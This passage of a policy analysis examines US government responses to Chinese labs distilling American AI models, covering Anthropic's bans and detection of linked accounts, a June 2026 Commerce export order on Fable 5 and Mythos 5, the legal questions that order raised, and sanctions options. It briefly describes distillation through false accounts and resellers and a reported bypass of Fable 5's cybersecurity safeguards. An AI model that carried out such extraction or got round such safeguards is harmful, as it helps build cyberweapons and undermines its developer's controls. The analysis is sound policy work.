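Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers was at first based on location, so Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries could still use its models. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other places where Anthropic does not sell, and gave distillation as one of the reasons. The ban also covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, and an Anthropic executive acknowledged that competitors would probably pick up some of the lost business. A government rule would at least keep the strictest company from losing business this way, because it would bind its competitors too.

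The ban did not keep Chinese users out. According to Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Anthropic "quietly flourished in China" because businesses there, including large technology companies, got around its restrictions. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban*, the company relies on detection systems to find such accounts and reportedly demands identity documents, including government-issued ones, from some that it flags.

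An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what that person will do with the answers. For that, a company has to watch how people use the model, and one account rarely gives much away. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account made

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges a day.

When a distiller spreads its queries across thousands of accounts, a busy programmer could easily send more queries than a typical account in the group. A cap on each account would therefore annoy honest customers and barely slow the distiller. The company has to recognize that the accounts are being used together.

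In October 2026, Anthropic reported much better results. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working it produces to reach an answer, which is especially useful for training another model. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews. If that figure refers to users, it could still mean up to 100,000 false alarms per 100 million users.

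The difference between 90 and 99 percent is larger than it looks. Suppose the safeguards had reduced the Alibaba campaign's 28.8 million exchanges in the same proportion:

| Reduction | Exchanges left | Compared with the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.88 million | More than three times as many |
| 99 percent | 288,000 | About a third as many |

A lab could do a lot with the first amount but would have to be much more selective with the second, although the Shanghai researchers managed with 10,750 examples.

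Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so the true reduction may be smaller. The figures on reasoning are also weak evidence about the extraction of finished answers, such as working code, which any paying customer must be able to see. A lab that Anthropic blocks can also use another company's model. Still, even a 90 percent cut would exceed any effect on distillation that anyone has shown for a government measure.

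### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added cybersecurity safeguards. The company had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Three days after the Fable 5 release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or releasing either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

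Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working.

The government then withdrew the controls in two steps. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. These organizations run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Under the letter's wording, a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could therefore work on Mythos 5 again but not on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Miller's (2026) *Trump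 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to the company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

#### Why Commerce acted

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the bypass could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and it found only minor vulnerabilities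 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, and if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order did little for security, since a foreign spy could have used that model instead. The government has not published the evidence that would settle the point, and Lutnick did not explain in his second letter how Anthropic had resolved the concern. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

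Neither of the reported concerns was about copying, so the episode shows how an export control on access works in practice, but not whether one would stop distillation. The order kept everyone from using Fable 5 for two and a half weeks, including Chinese labs, hospitals and banks. During that time, the labs could still query any older Claude model they had access to.

### A private letter with the force of law

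Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, and Commerce does not have to publish it or ask for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

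One of the two legal authorities Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. The published text lists the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as its Chinese example, and the uses it forbids mostly involve developing, operating or maintaining military equipment. Commerce could argue that a user in Canada might pass Fable's answers to Chinese intelligence, but the same is true of almost any product, and this argument would turn a rule about a few countries into one about all of them. Using the section against distillation would be even harder, because a commercial lab such as Moonshot is not a military intelligence service.

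The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. It suits a sudden threat because Congress expressly allowed Commerce to impose a control by informing a single person. But in FindLaw's copy of the statute, the power applies only to technology already identified through a process that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments and a period for public comment.

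In July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about this procedure. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-offs that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is fair as far as the letter itself is concerned, but it does not settle whether the agencies had ever identified frontier models as an emerging technology. Without that step, the ECRA provision does not apply.

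After a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such work. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow President Trump's June executive order. Testing under the executive order is voluntary, but a developer that heard Kessler would reasonably conclude that declining could lead BIS to restrict its models.

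### Is using a model an export?

Whatever authority Commerce cites, it can require an export license only for an export. To treat ordinary use of Fable 5 as one, it needs three premises:

1. The model is an item that export law controls.
2. Giving someone access to the model releases it to that person.
3. Releasing a controlled item to a foreigner is an export, even inside the United States.

The third premise is the strongest. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to people who have become American citizens or permanent residents.

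#### The model as a controlled item

The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States that is not published or otherwise exempt, although most items need no license for most destinations. Model weights easily fall within that scope. BIS had already classified some as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was unenforced but still formally in place in June.

Lutnick, however, restricted the models and not just their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a first. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the law firm points out that Lutnick did not identify that other item. Commerce could probably fix this by rewriting the letter. It could also publish a control in the temporary category that BIS keeps for items it has not yet classified, with technical thresholds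 that apply to every developer. A general control would be fairer than singling out one company, but it would not help with the second premise.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could escape the EAR because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This is a poor argument for Anthropic because it conflicts with the company's best defense, which is that users never receive the model and so Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

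#### Access as a release

Commerce's case is weakest on the second premise. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer, while the weights, source code and design stay on the server. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology was not a release if nobody actually revealed the technology.

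BIS's rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly follow. BIS counts showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, but expressly excludes handing over object code. A Fable user gets less than someone who receives object code, who at least has a working copy of the program.

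This comparison has a limit that Harvard Law Review does not mention. The exclusion covers only foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sends object code to Lyon has made an ordinary export. For users abroad, BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud services are more useful:

| Date | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Do the EAR cover the sale of computing capacity over the internet? | No, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology |
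| January 2011 | Does a cloud provider that employs foreign IT staff become a deemed exporter of its customers' data? | No |
| November 2014 | Does a foreigner who uses software on an American server receive an export of that software? | No, though there may be an export of technology |

BIS (2009) added that a cloud provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The 2011 opinion, which Nixon Peabody (2011) describes, dealt with the provider's own staff. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to Claude, in which a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, as someone prompting a chatbot does.

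Commerce can depart from these opinions. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and it was not considering software whose answers could train a rival model. But companies have relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips is also consistent with them, because it regulates deliveries to the data center rather than the rental itself.

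Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce might get around this problem by treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack with controlled tools. Anthropic clearly sends its answers to users, so nobody would have to ask whether it had released the model, and BIS left room for this theory when it mentioned technology in 2014. The theory might support a ban on certain dangerous answers, but it is a poor basis for banning all use of a model, since most answers are harmless. It would also do little to stop distillation, because distillers mostly want things like solved coding problems, which seldom have anything to do with a controlled item.

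### Could distillation make access a release?

Distillation gives Commerce a better argument that providing access to a model releases the model as a whole. A release requires the provider to reveal something about the technology, and a distiller can learn a good deal about what a model can do by asking it enough questions. If a lab can rebuild much of Claude's coding ability from Claude's answers, it has obtained something valuable that Anthropic meant to keep on its servers. On this view, access gradually transfers the model. Anthropic's repeated warnings that Chinese labs extract its models' capabilities this way give the argument some support.

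Harvard Law Review replies that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as a release. BIS does not treat object code as a release, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backward from it to something like the source code.

That reply works for possible extraction, but Anthropic has described extraction that it says actually happened. A better objection is that the distiller never gets the item that Commerce controls. It trains a different model, with different weights, which acquires some of the original's skills.

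The argument also proves too little to justify an order like the one in June. An ordinary user who asks Claude 20 questions a day would need

800,000 ÷ 20 = 40,000 days, or about 110 years,

to collect as many answers as DeepSeek used in its demonstration. If extraction is what makes access a release, the law should apply to people who extract on a large scale and leave the dentist in Toronto alone.

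### The bill that would change the law

Congress could settle part of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, Representative Lawler's bill to add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gives the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill.

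Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. They are probably right, but the bill does not prove it. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law covers, and a court would give limited weight to a bill that only one chamber has approved. The Senate sponsors said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

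The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for copying. In the House version, as Freshfields describes it, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a network to reach an item under American jurisdiction from another location. BIS could try to apply that to a model on a server. According to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, the Senate version covers only rented computing power ("infrastructure as a service"), and only items on the Commerce Control List. Claude is a finished service rather than rented infrastructure, and BIS repealed the weights code in November, so the list has no entry written for AI models. The Senate text would therefore help BIS stop Alibaba from renting Nvidia chips, but probably not from sending prompts to Claude. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure.

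Both versions would only authorize BIS to require licenses. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, users and uses need one. The sponsors have mostly talked about chips.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, brought the only known legal challenge to the June order. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's argument that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute.

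Legion also argued that the order restricted "informational materials", such as publications and films, which the sanctions statute protects. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. The regulations do generally lack it, but Congress wrote the same limit into the ECRA provision that Lutnick cited. Legion's argument is therefore stronger than the essay suggests, although Legion would still have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's answers resemble a book or a newspaper.

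Export control decisions are hard to challenge in court because ECRA exempts them from the general statute that people use to sue federal agencies. A plaintiff normally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted unreasonably.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and there is no public sign that the court has ruled. A judge may find the case moot. Legion could respond that the government should not escape review by withdrawing an order that it might issue again. In support, it could cite Lutnick's second letter, which reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and Kessler's remark about tools.

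### Sorting users by nationality

Even if Commerce had clearly had the legal authority to issue the order, Anthropic could not have carried it out as written. A company can usually estimate where a user is, but the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. A user's location does not establish citizenship, and neither does a credit card or an American driver's license. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to see a passport or immigration papers from each user.

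Anthropic would also have had to check people it never deals with, because many companies build Claude into their own products, as Legion did, and only those companies know who uses them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to establish users' nationality. Few had reason to build them earlier, since BIS had told the industry in 2009 that it did not have to ask users' nationality.

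Commerce can impose civil penalties on exporters who break the rules unknowingly, so Anthropic risked a penalty for each foreigner it failed to identify. Shutting the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply at short notice. European politicians began to talk of an American "kill switch", though Lutnick had formally only required a license.

The June 26 letter avoided the problem by listing organizations. A hospital or power company on the list could give its foreign staff access to Mythos 5 without checking their citizenship. A list works for a powerful model with a few hundred customers, but it would be hard to use for a public model with hundreds of millions of users, and distillers get their answers from public models.

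Nationality is also a poor way to identify customers who will copy a model. A rule based on it would shut out a French hospital that has never trained a model, while distillers could evade it by lying about who they are, as they already do. An export rule would help prosecutors in one way, because ECRA also punishes anyone who causes or assists a violation. A reseller supplying Chinese labs could then face export charges as well as fraud charges. But prosecutors would still have to find the reseller, who may well live outside the United States.

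A rule designed for distillation would instead require companies to identify the organization behind any large group of linked accounts, and to cut off its access if it is collecting answers to train a rival model. The leading companies already try to do this, but they can't see each other's traffic or what American intelligence agencies know about the resellers. The government can help with both without deciding whether a prompt is an export.

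## Blacklisting and sanctioning Chinese AI firms

When Anthropic closes a Chinese lab's accounts, the lab can open new ones through another reseller. The US government can act against the lab itself by cutting off its American suppliers, freezing its assets or prosecuting its staff. Officials threatened sanctions in July 2026, but by mid-October they had not blacklisted any company for distillation. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had been on the Entity List since January 2025 for a different reason. Zhipu kept distilling American models until mid-2026, according to the three security agencies' September advisory.

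### Five measures compared

| Measure | Legal test | What it cuts off | Whom it binds abroad | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe the firm threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Goods, software and technology under the EAR | Anyone supplying the firm with such items | Unanimous vote of the agencies on the listing committee |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | A declared national emergency, and conduct that the president's order covers | Nearly all business with Americans, and assets in the United States | Foreigners who use American banks or suppliers; those who help the firm risk sanctions too | Treasury removes the firm, or the president ends the program |
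| Pentagon list (Section 1260H) | The firm is a "Chinese military company" operating in the United States, even indirectly | Pentagon contracts and, from mid-2027, many indirect purchases | Only companies that want to supply the Pentagon | The Pentagon removes the firm, or a court orders it to |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, major theft of American trade secrets | At least five penalties from a list of twelve | Depends on the penalties | The president tells Congress that the conduct has stopped, or grants a waiver |
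| Prosecution | Proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt | A convicted person's liberty, or a company's money | Defendants whom another country will arrest and extradite | Acquittal, dismissal, a completed sentence or a pardon |

The Entity List restricts exports to a company but not the company's own sales. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* says a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". This is roughly right about a lab's access to American technology, but Americans could still use the lab's models. For example, Zhipu is listed, and Americans can legally download its open weights today. Using Zhipu's own online service requires more care, because a programmer who uploads unpublished code to it may be exporting software to a listed company.

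A listed company can ask to be removed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the request takes about 15 hours to prepare. Getting it approved is much harder because any one of the agencies can block a removal, while adding a company takes only a majority of them.

Blocking sanctions are much more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president would declare an emergency over the copying of American models, and the Treasury could then bar Americans from almost all dealings with a lab. International dollar payments usually pass through American banks, so many foreign customers would also have trouble paying it.

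Even these sanctions might not stop Americans from downloading free weights. The statute protects "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that protection in blocking President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would treat model weights the same way. The more immediate problem for large companies is that sanctions would forbid them to sign agreements with the developer. Some new Chinese licenses require big commercial users to negotiate such agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

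The Treasury also has a narrower list of Chinese military and surveillance companies whose shares Americans may not trade. Being added to it would matter to Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but would have little effect on a lab with no publicly traded shares.

Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 require the theft of a trade secret. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether a model's outputs qualify, and the law would mostly duplicate other sanctions. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools, which were much easier to describe as trade secrets than answers a company sells to its users.

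Prosecutors could bring charges of economic espionage, or of unauthorized computer access based on the false accounts. They would have little chance of arresting an engineer in Beijing, so a better target is a reseller who lives in or travels through a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. A trial would also make public some of the account records that foreign governments have not seen, though Anthropic might not want its detection methods examined in court.

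### Zhipu after eighteen months on the list

BIS listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernization. Suppliers then needed a license to send Zhipu anything covered by the EAR, however ordinary, and BIS would presume denial. The listing also kept Zhipu from benefiting in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers case by case.

Blacklisting Zhipu had a limited effect on its supply of advanced chips, because every company headquartered in China already needed a license for them. Zhipu rationed new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026 because it was short of computing power, but Chinese labs that weren't blacklisted were short of it too. A blacklisted company could also rent chips abroad, and BIS's November 2026 limit on such rentals applies equally to Zhipu and to Chinese labs that aren't blacklisted, such as Moonshot.

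The listing also did not stop Zhipu from querying American models. Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services, using software on an American server does not count as exporting it, so a company does not break the Entity List rules merely by answering a listed firm's prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own bans on Chinese users, but a lab that was already evading those bans with false accounts could easily have evaded a license requirement the same way.

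Zhipu's models kept improving after Washington blacklisted the company. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. By contrast, British and American government testers had found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than other frontier models in cyber capabilities, according to Axios.

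Zhipu might have done even better with easy access to American equipment, so its success does not prove that the listing was useless. But earlier cases suggest that a listing rarely stops an AI company from operating. BIS listed SenseTime and iFlytek in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and both went on to build large language models, iFlytek by training on Huawei's chips.

The case also exposes a problem with deterrence, because BIS had already listed Zhipu for its military work, and Zhipu had no good standing with BIS left to lose by distilling Claude. The list can discourage copying only if a company still has something to lose, or a realistic prospect of removal if it stops copying.

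### The listings that Commerce held back

A listing takes effect only when Commerce publishes it, so the public may not know what the listing committee has decided about a company. In 2025 the committee approved listings for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Commerce had still not published them in June 2026 because the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarized in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

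Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), the Russian state news agency's summary of the same report, adds that at least 75 of the Chinese organizations waiting to go on the list work on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had reportedly been trying to avoid new Chinese listings since late 2025. Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington research center, said Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

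Distillation was probably not the main reason for DeepSeek's planned listing. The committee voted before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, although OpenAI had already complained about DeepSeek. American officials had also accused the company of helping China's military and intelligence services. According to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, the decision to delay the listing came before Trump visited Xi Jinping in China.

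This decision is separate from one about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to put DeepSeek on that list, according to Just Security. The Pentagon makes that decision under a different law, and Commerce's choice to wait does not bind it. Unlike a Commerce listing, a Pentagon listing would not require anyone to get an export license. It would mainly damage DeepSeek's reputation and keep its products away from defense contractors.

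The Chinese foreign ministry used the June report to repeat its objections to the Entity List. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the decision, if true, "a positive signal" for relations. Beijing therefore had reason to think it could delay further listings by keeping relations calm.

### The threats of July

Five weeks later, the administration sounded much tougher. On July 21, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He also said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in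 many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk recounts, but the government has not published them.

Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. Kratsios, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made similar accusations. Axios had reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from that idea. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a vital part of open innovation.

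Moonshot does not seem to have faced any formal penalty for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. In late November, the House committees were still urging the government to impose consequences for copying.

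The government has restricted its own use of Chinese models. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order protects government data, but DeepSeek had hardly any federal business to lose, and the order does not make copying American models more expensive.

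An unused threat can still be useful if the labs believe it. But these labs knew from the June report that Commerce had left an approved listing of DeepSeek unpublished for months. A more believable threat would have named the conduct that would trigger a listing and set a deadline for ending it.

### The trade truce and the Affiliates Rule

The main obstacle to new listings is the risk of Chinese retaliation. American AI companies sell so little in China that Beijing could not hurt them much directly, but it can restrict exports of minerals that other American industries need. Just Security cites CSIS research finding that the United States has little protection against a long cutoff and no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets.

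On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. In November, the United States and China suspended both measures for a year as part of a truce.

The Affiliates Rule would make listings considerably harder to evade. Kharon, a risk intelligence company cited by Just Security, found that some listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The rule would cover such a subsidiary automatically, and the restrictions could pass down a chain of companies. If Zhipu owned half of company A and company A owned half of company B, Zhipu's share of B would be only

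0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent,

but B would still fall under the rule because A did. A company that Zhipu's founders owned personally would not be covered, unless BIS listed the founders too.

BIS has extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027, and the rule will return then unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce, which runs out on the same day. In a matching concession, China extended its own suspension of export controls for two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Those controls, imposed in April 2025, barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organizations.

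Until then, American exporters do not have to treat a company as restricted just because a listed company owns half of it. They still need a license if they know the listed parent will end up with the goods.

Listings are hard to use against distillation now because the short extension gives both sides a reason to avoid provocations before January, and listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would be an obvious provocation. In the July statement that CSET translated, China's Commerce Ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" if American action substantially harmed its interests.

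Washington could use the listings as bargaining chips, but this would weaken them as a response to copying, because a lab that expects its listing to depend on the next trade deal has little reason to change how it trains its models. Trump made a similar trade in 2018, after the Commerce Department cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. After Xi intervened, Trump had the ban replaced with a $1 billion fine and new management.

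### A plan in phases

Just Security's plan tries to manage the risk of retaliation by starting with mild measures and announcing what would reverse them. It has three phases:

1. BIS puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial and a narrow exception for talks about AI safety.
2. The president declares an emergency under IEEPA and forbids American cloud companies to sell the listed labs computing power for training. The Treasury freezes the assets of individual executives, engineers and account resellers involved in the copying. The government also uses its lists of Chinese military companies.
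3. If the labs continue, the Treasury imposes full blocking sanctions on them and threatens foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that help them. Companies at least half owned by the labs come under the sanctions automatically.

A lab could reduce the pressure by stopping the campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts, provided that Washington could verify both. That would be difficult, because Anthropic can see when suspicious traffic falls but can't tell whether the lab has stopped copying or found a reseller that is better at hiding.

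The November rule on rented chips, issued after the article appeared, covers part of the second phase. The proposed cloud ban would restrict the listed labs further because it would also apply to data centers inside the United States and to rentals too small to trigger the November rule. Small rentals matter because a lab needs few chips to fine-tune an existing model on copied answers.

The best part of the plan is sanctioning the resellers. They are directly responsible for the false accounts, they often need foreign banks and payment companies, and Beijing has less reason to defend them than to defend a national champion. Washington could start with them without waiting for the first phase or listing DeepSeek.

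The first phase would have little direct effect on copying, as Zhipu's case shows. Its main value would be to make the later threats believable. That is a reasonable purpose, but it risks Chinese retaliation for a measure that would probably change little by itself. A government not prepared to reach the second phase would do better not to start the first.

### Punishing the fraud

Fedasiuk agrees that Washington already has the legal powers it needs, but wants it to use them only against industrial-scale fraud. He argues that a general ban on distillation would protect two or three frontier labs at the expense of every other developer who builds on existing models. In its public statements, the administration makes much the same distinction between industrial-scale fraud and other distillation.

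The approach has the practical advantage that officials could base a listing on false identities, payment records and attempts to evade detection, without having to prove how much an American model's answers improved a Chinese model.

But the government would have to decide what counts as industrial scale. According to Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax made more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek just over 150,000. A threshold of one million would exclude DeepSeek, the lab whose listing the government had already approved. The government could instead count fraudulent accounts, or combine all American companies' records, since a lab may query several companies' models. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek but has not published comparable figures.

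The fraud standard would also make a listing easier to explain to partner governments and easier to reverse. A lab could comply with a demand to close its false accounts and stop using resellers that operate them, but it could not credibly claim to have removed what its models had already learned.

### Objections from American users

Some of the strongest opposition comes from American companies that use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Huang has an interest in the success of open models because Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. The investor Bill Gurley argued in *The Washington Post* that treating open models as a danger to be licensed goes against free-market principles. Nearly 200 American startups signed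 a letter urging the government not to cut them off from Chinese open models, which China's Commerce Ministry cited approvingly.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected on different grounds, calling it "ironic" that companies claiming a fair-use right to train on public data restrict distillation of their own models.

The startups have good reason to oppose a ban and some reason to worry about blocking sanctions, which could stop them from buying support or paying for a hosted model. They have less to fear from an Entity List designation. TechRadar expects a backlash from American companies if the White House lists DeepSeek, but they could keep using DeepSeek's published weights. The government could avoid much of the opposition by explaining this clearly when it announces a listing.

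Sanctions could still affect users indirectly. A cautious bank or cloud provider may drop a model once its developer is on any government list, even when the law does not require it. If the Treasury blocked a lab, it could issue a general license that expressly allowed Americans to keep using weights already published. The lab would still get no new American income, but companies would not have to pay to replace a model in a hurry.

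### Bills and recommendations in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, has proposed a bill to counter distillation of American AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the draft would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly query the models to copy them, and to consider putting those organizations on the Entity List or imposing IEEPA sanctions. The government can already do all of this, but the bill would add a regular process, which would make it harder to leave a case unresolved for a year.

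As introduced, the U.S. Congress bill describes distillation authorized by a model's owner as legitimate research, "fundamentally distinct" from what it calls a model extraction attack. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies* (2026). The bill was part of a package of export control bills, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*.

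Huizenga submitted an amendment on the same subject in June. One definition in the text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) covers any foreign organization that attempts a model extraction attack. It also covers every organization headquartered in a "country of concern", whether or not it has copied anything. Congress should therefore make any penalties depend on copying, not just on meeting the definition.

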